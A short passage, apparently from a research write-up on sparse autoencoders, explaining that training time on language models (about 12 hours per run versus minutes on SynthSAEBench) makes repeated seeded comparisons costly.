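Training time is the main obstacle to repeating runs. An SAE on SynthSAEBench takes 15 to 20 minutes to train on one GPU, so repeats are easy there, but the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on language models took about 12 hours each. Comparing one new design with three baselines, with three seeds for each, would need 12 such runs, or about six days on a single GPU, at just one sparsity level.
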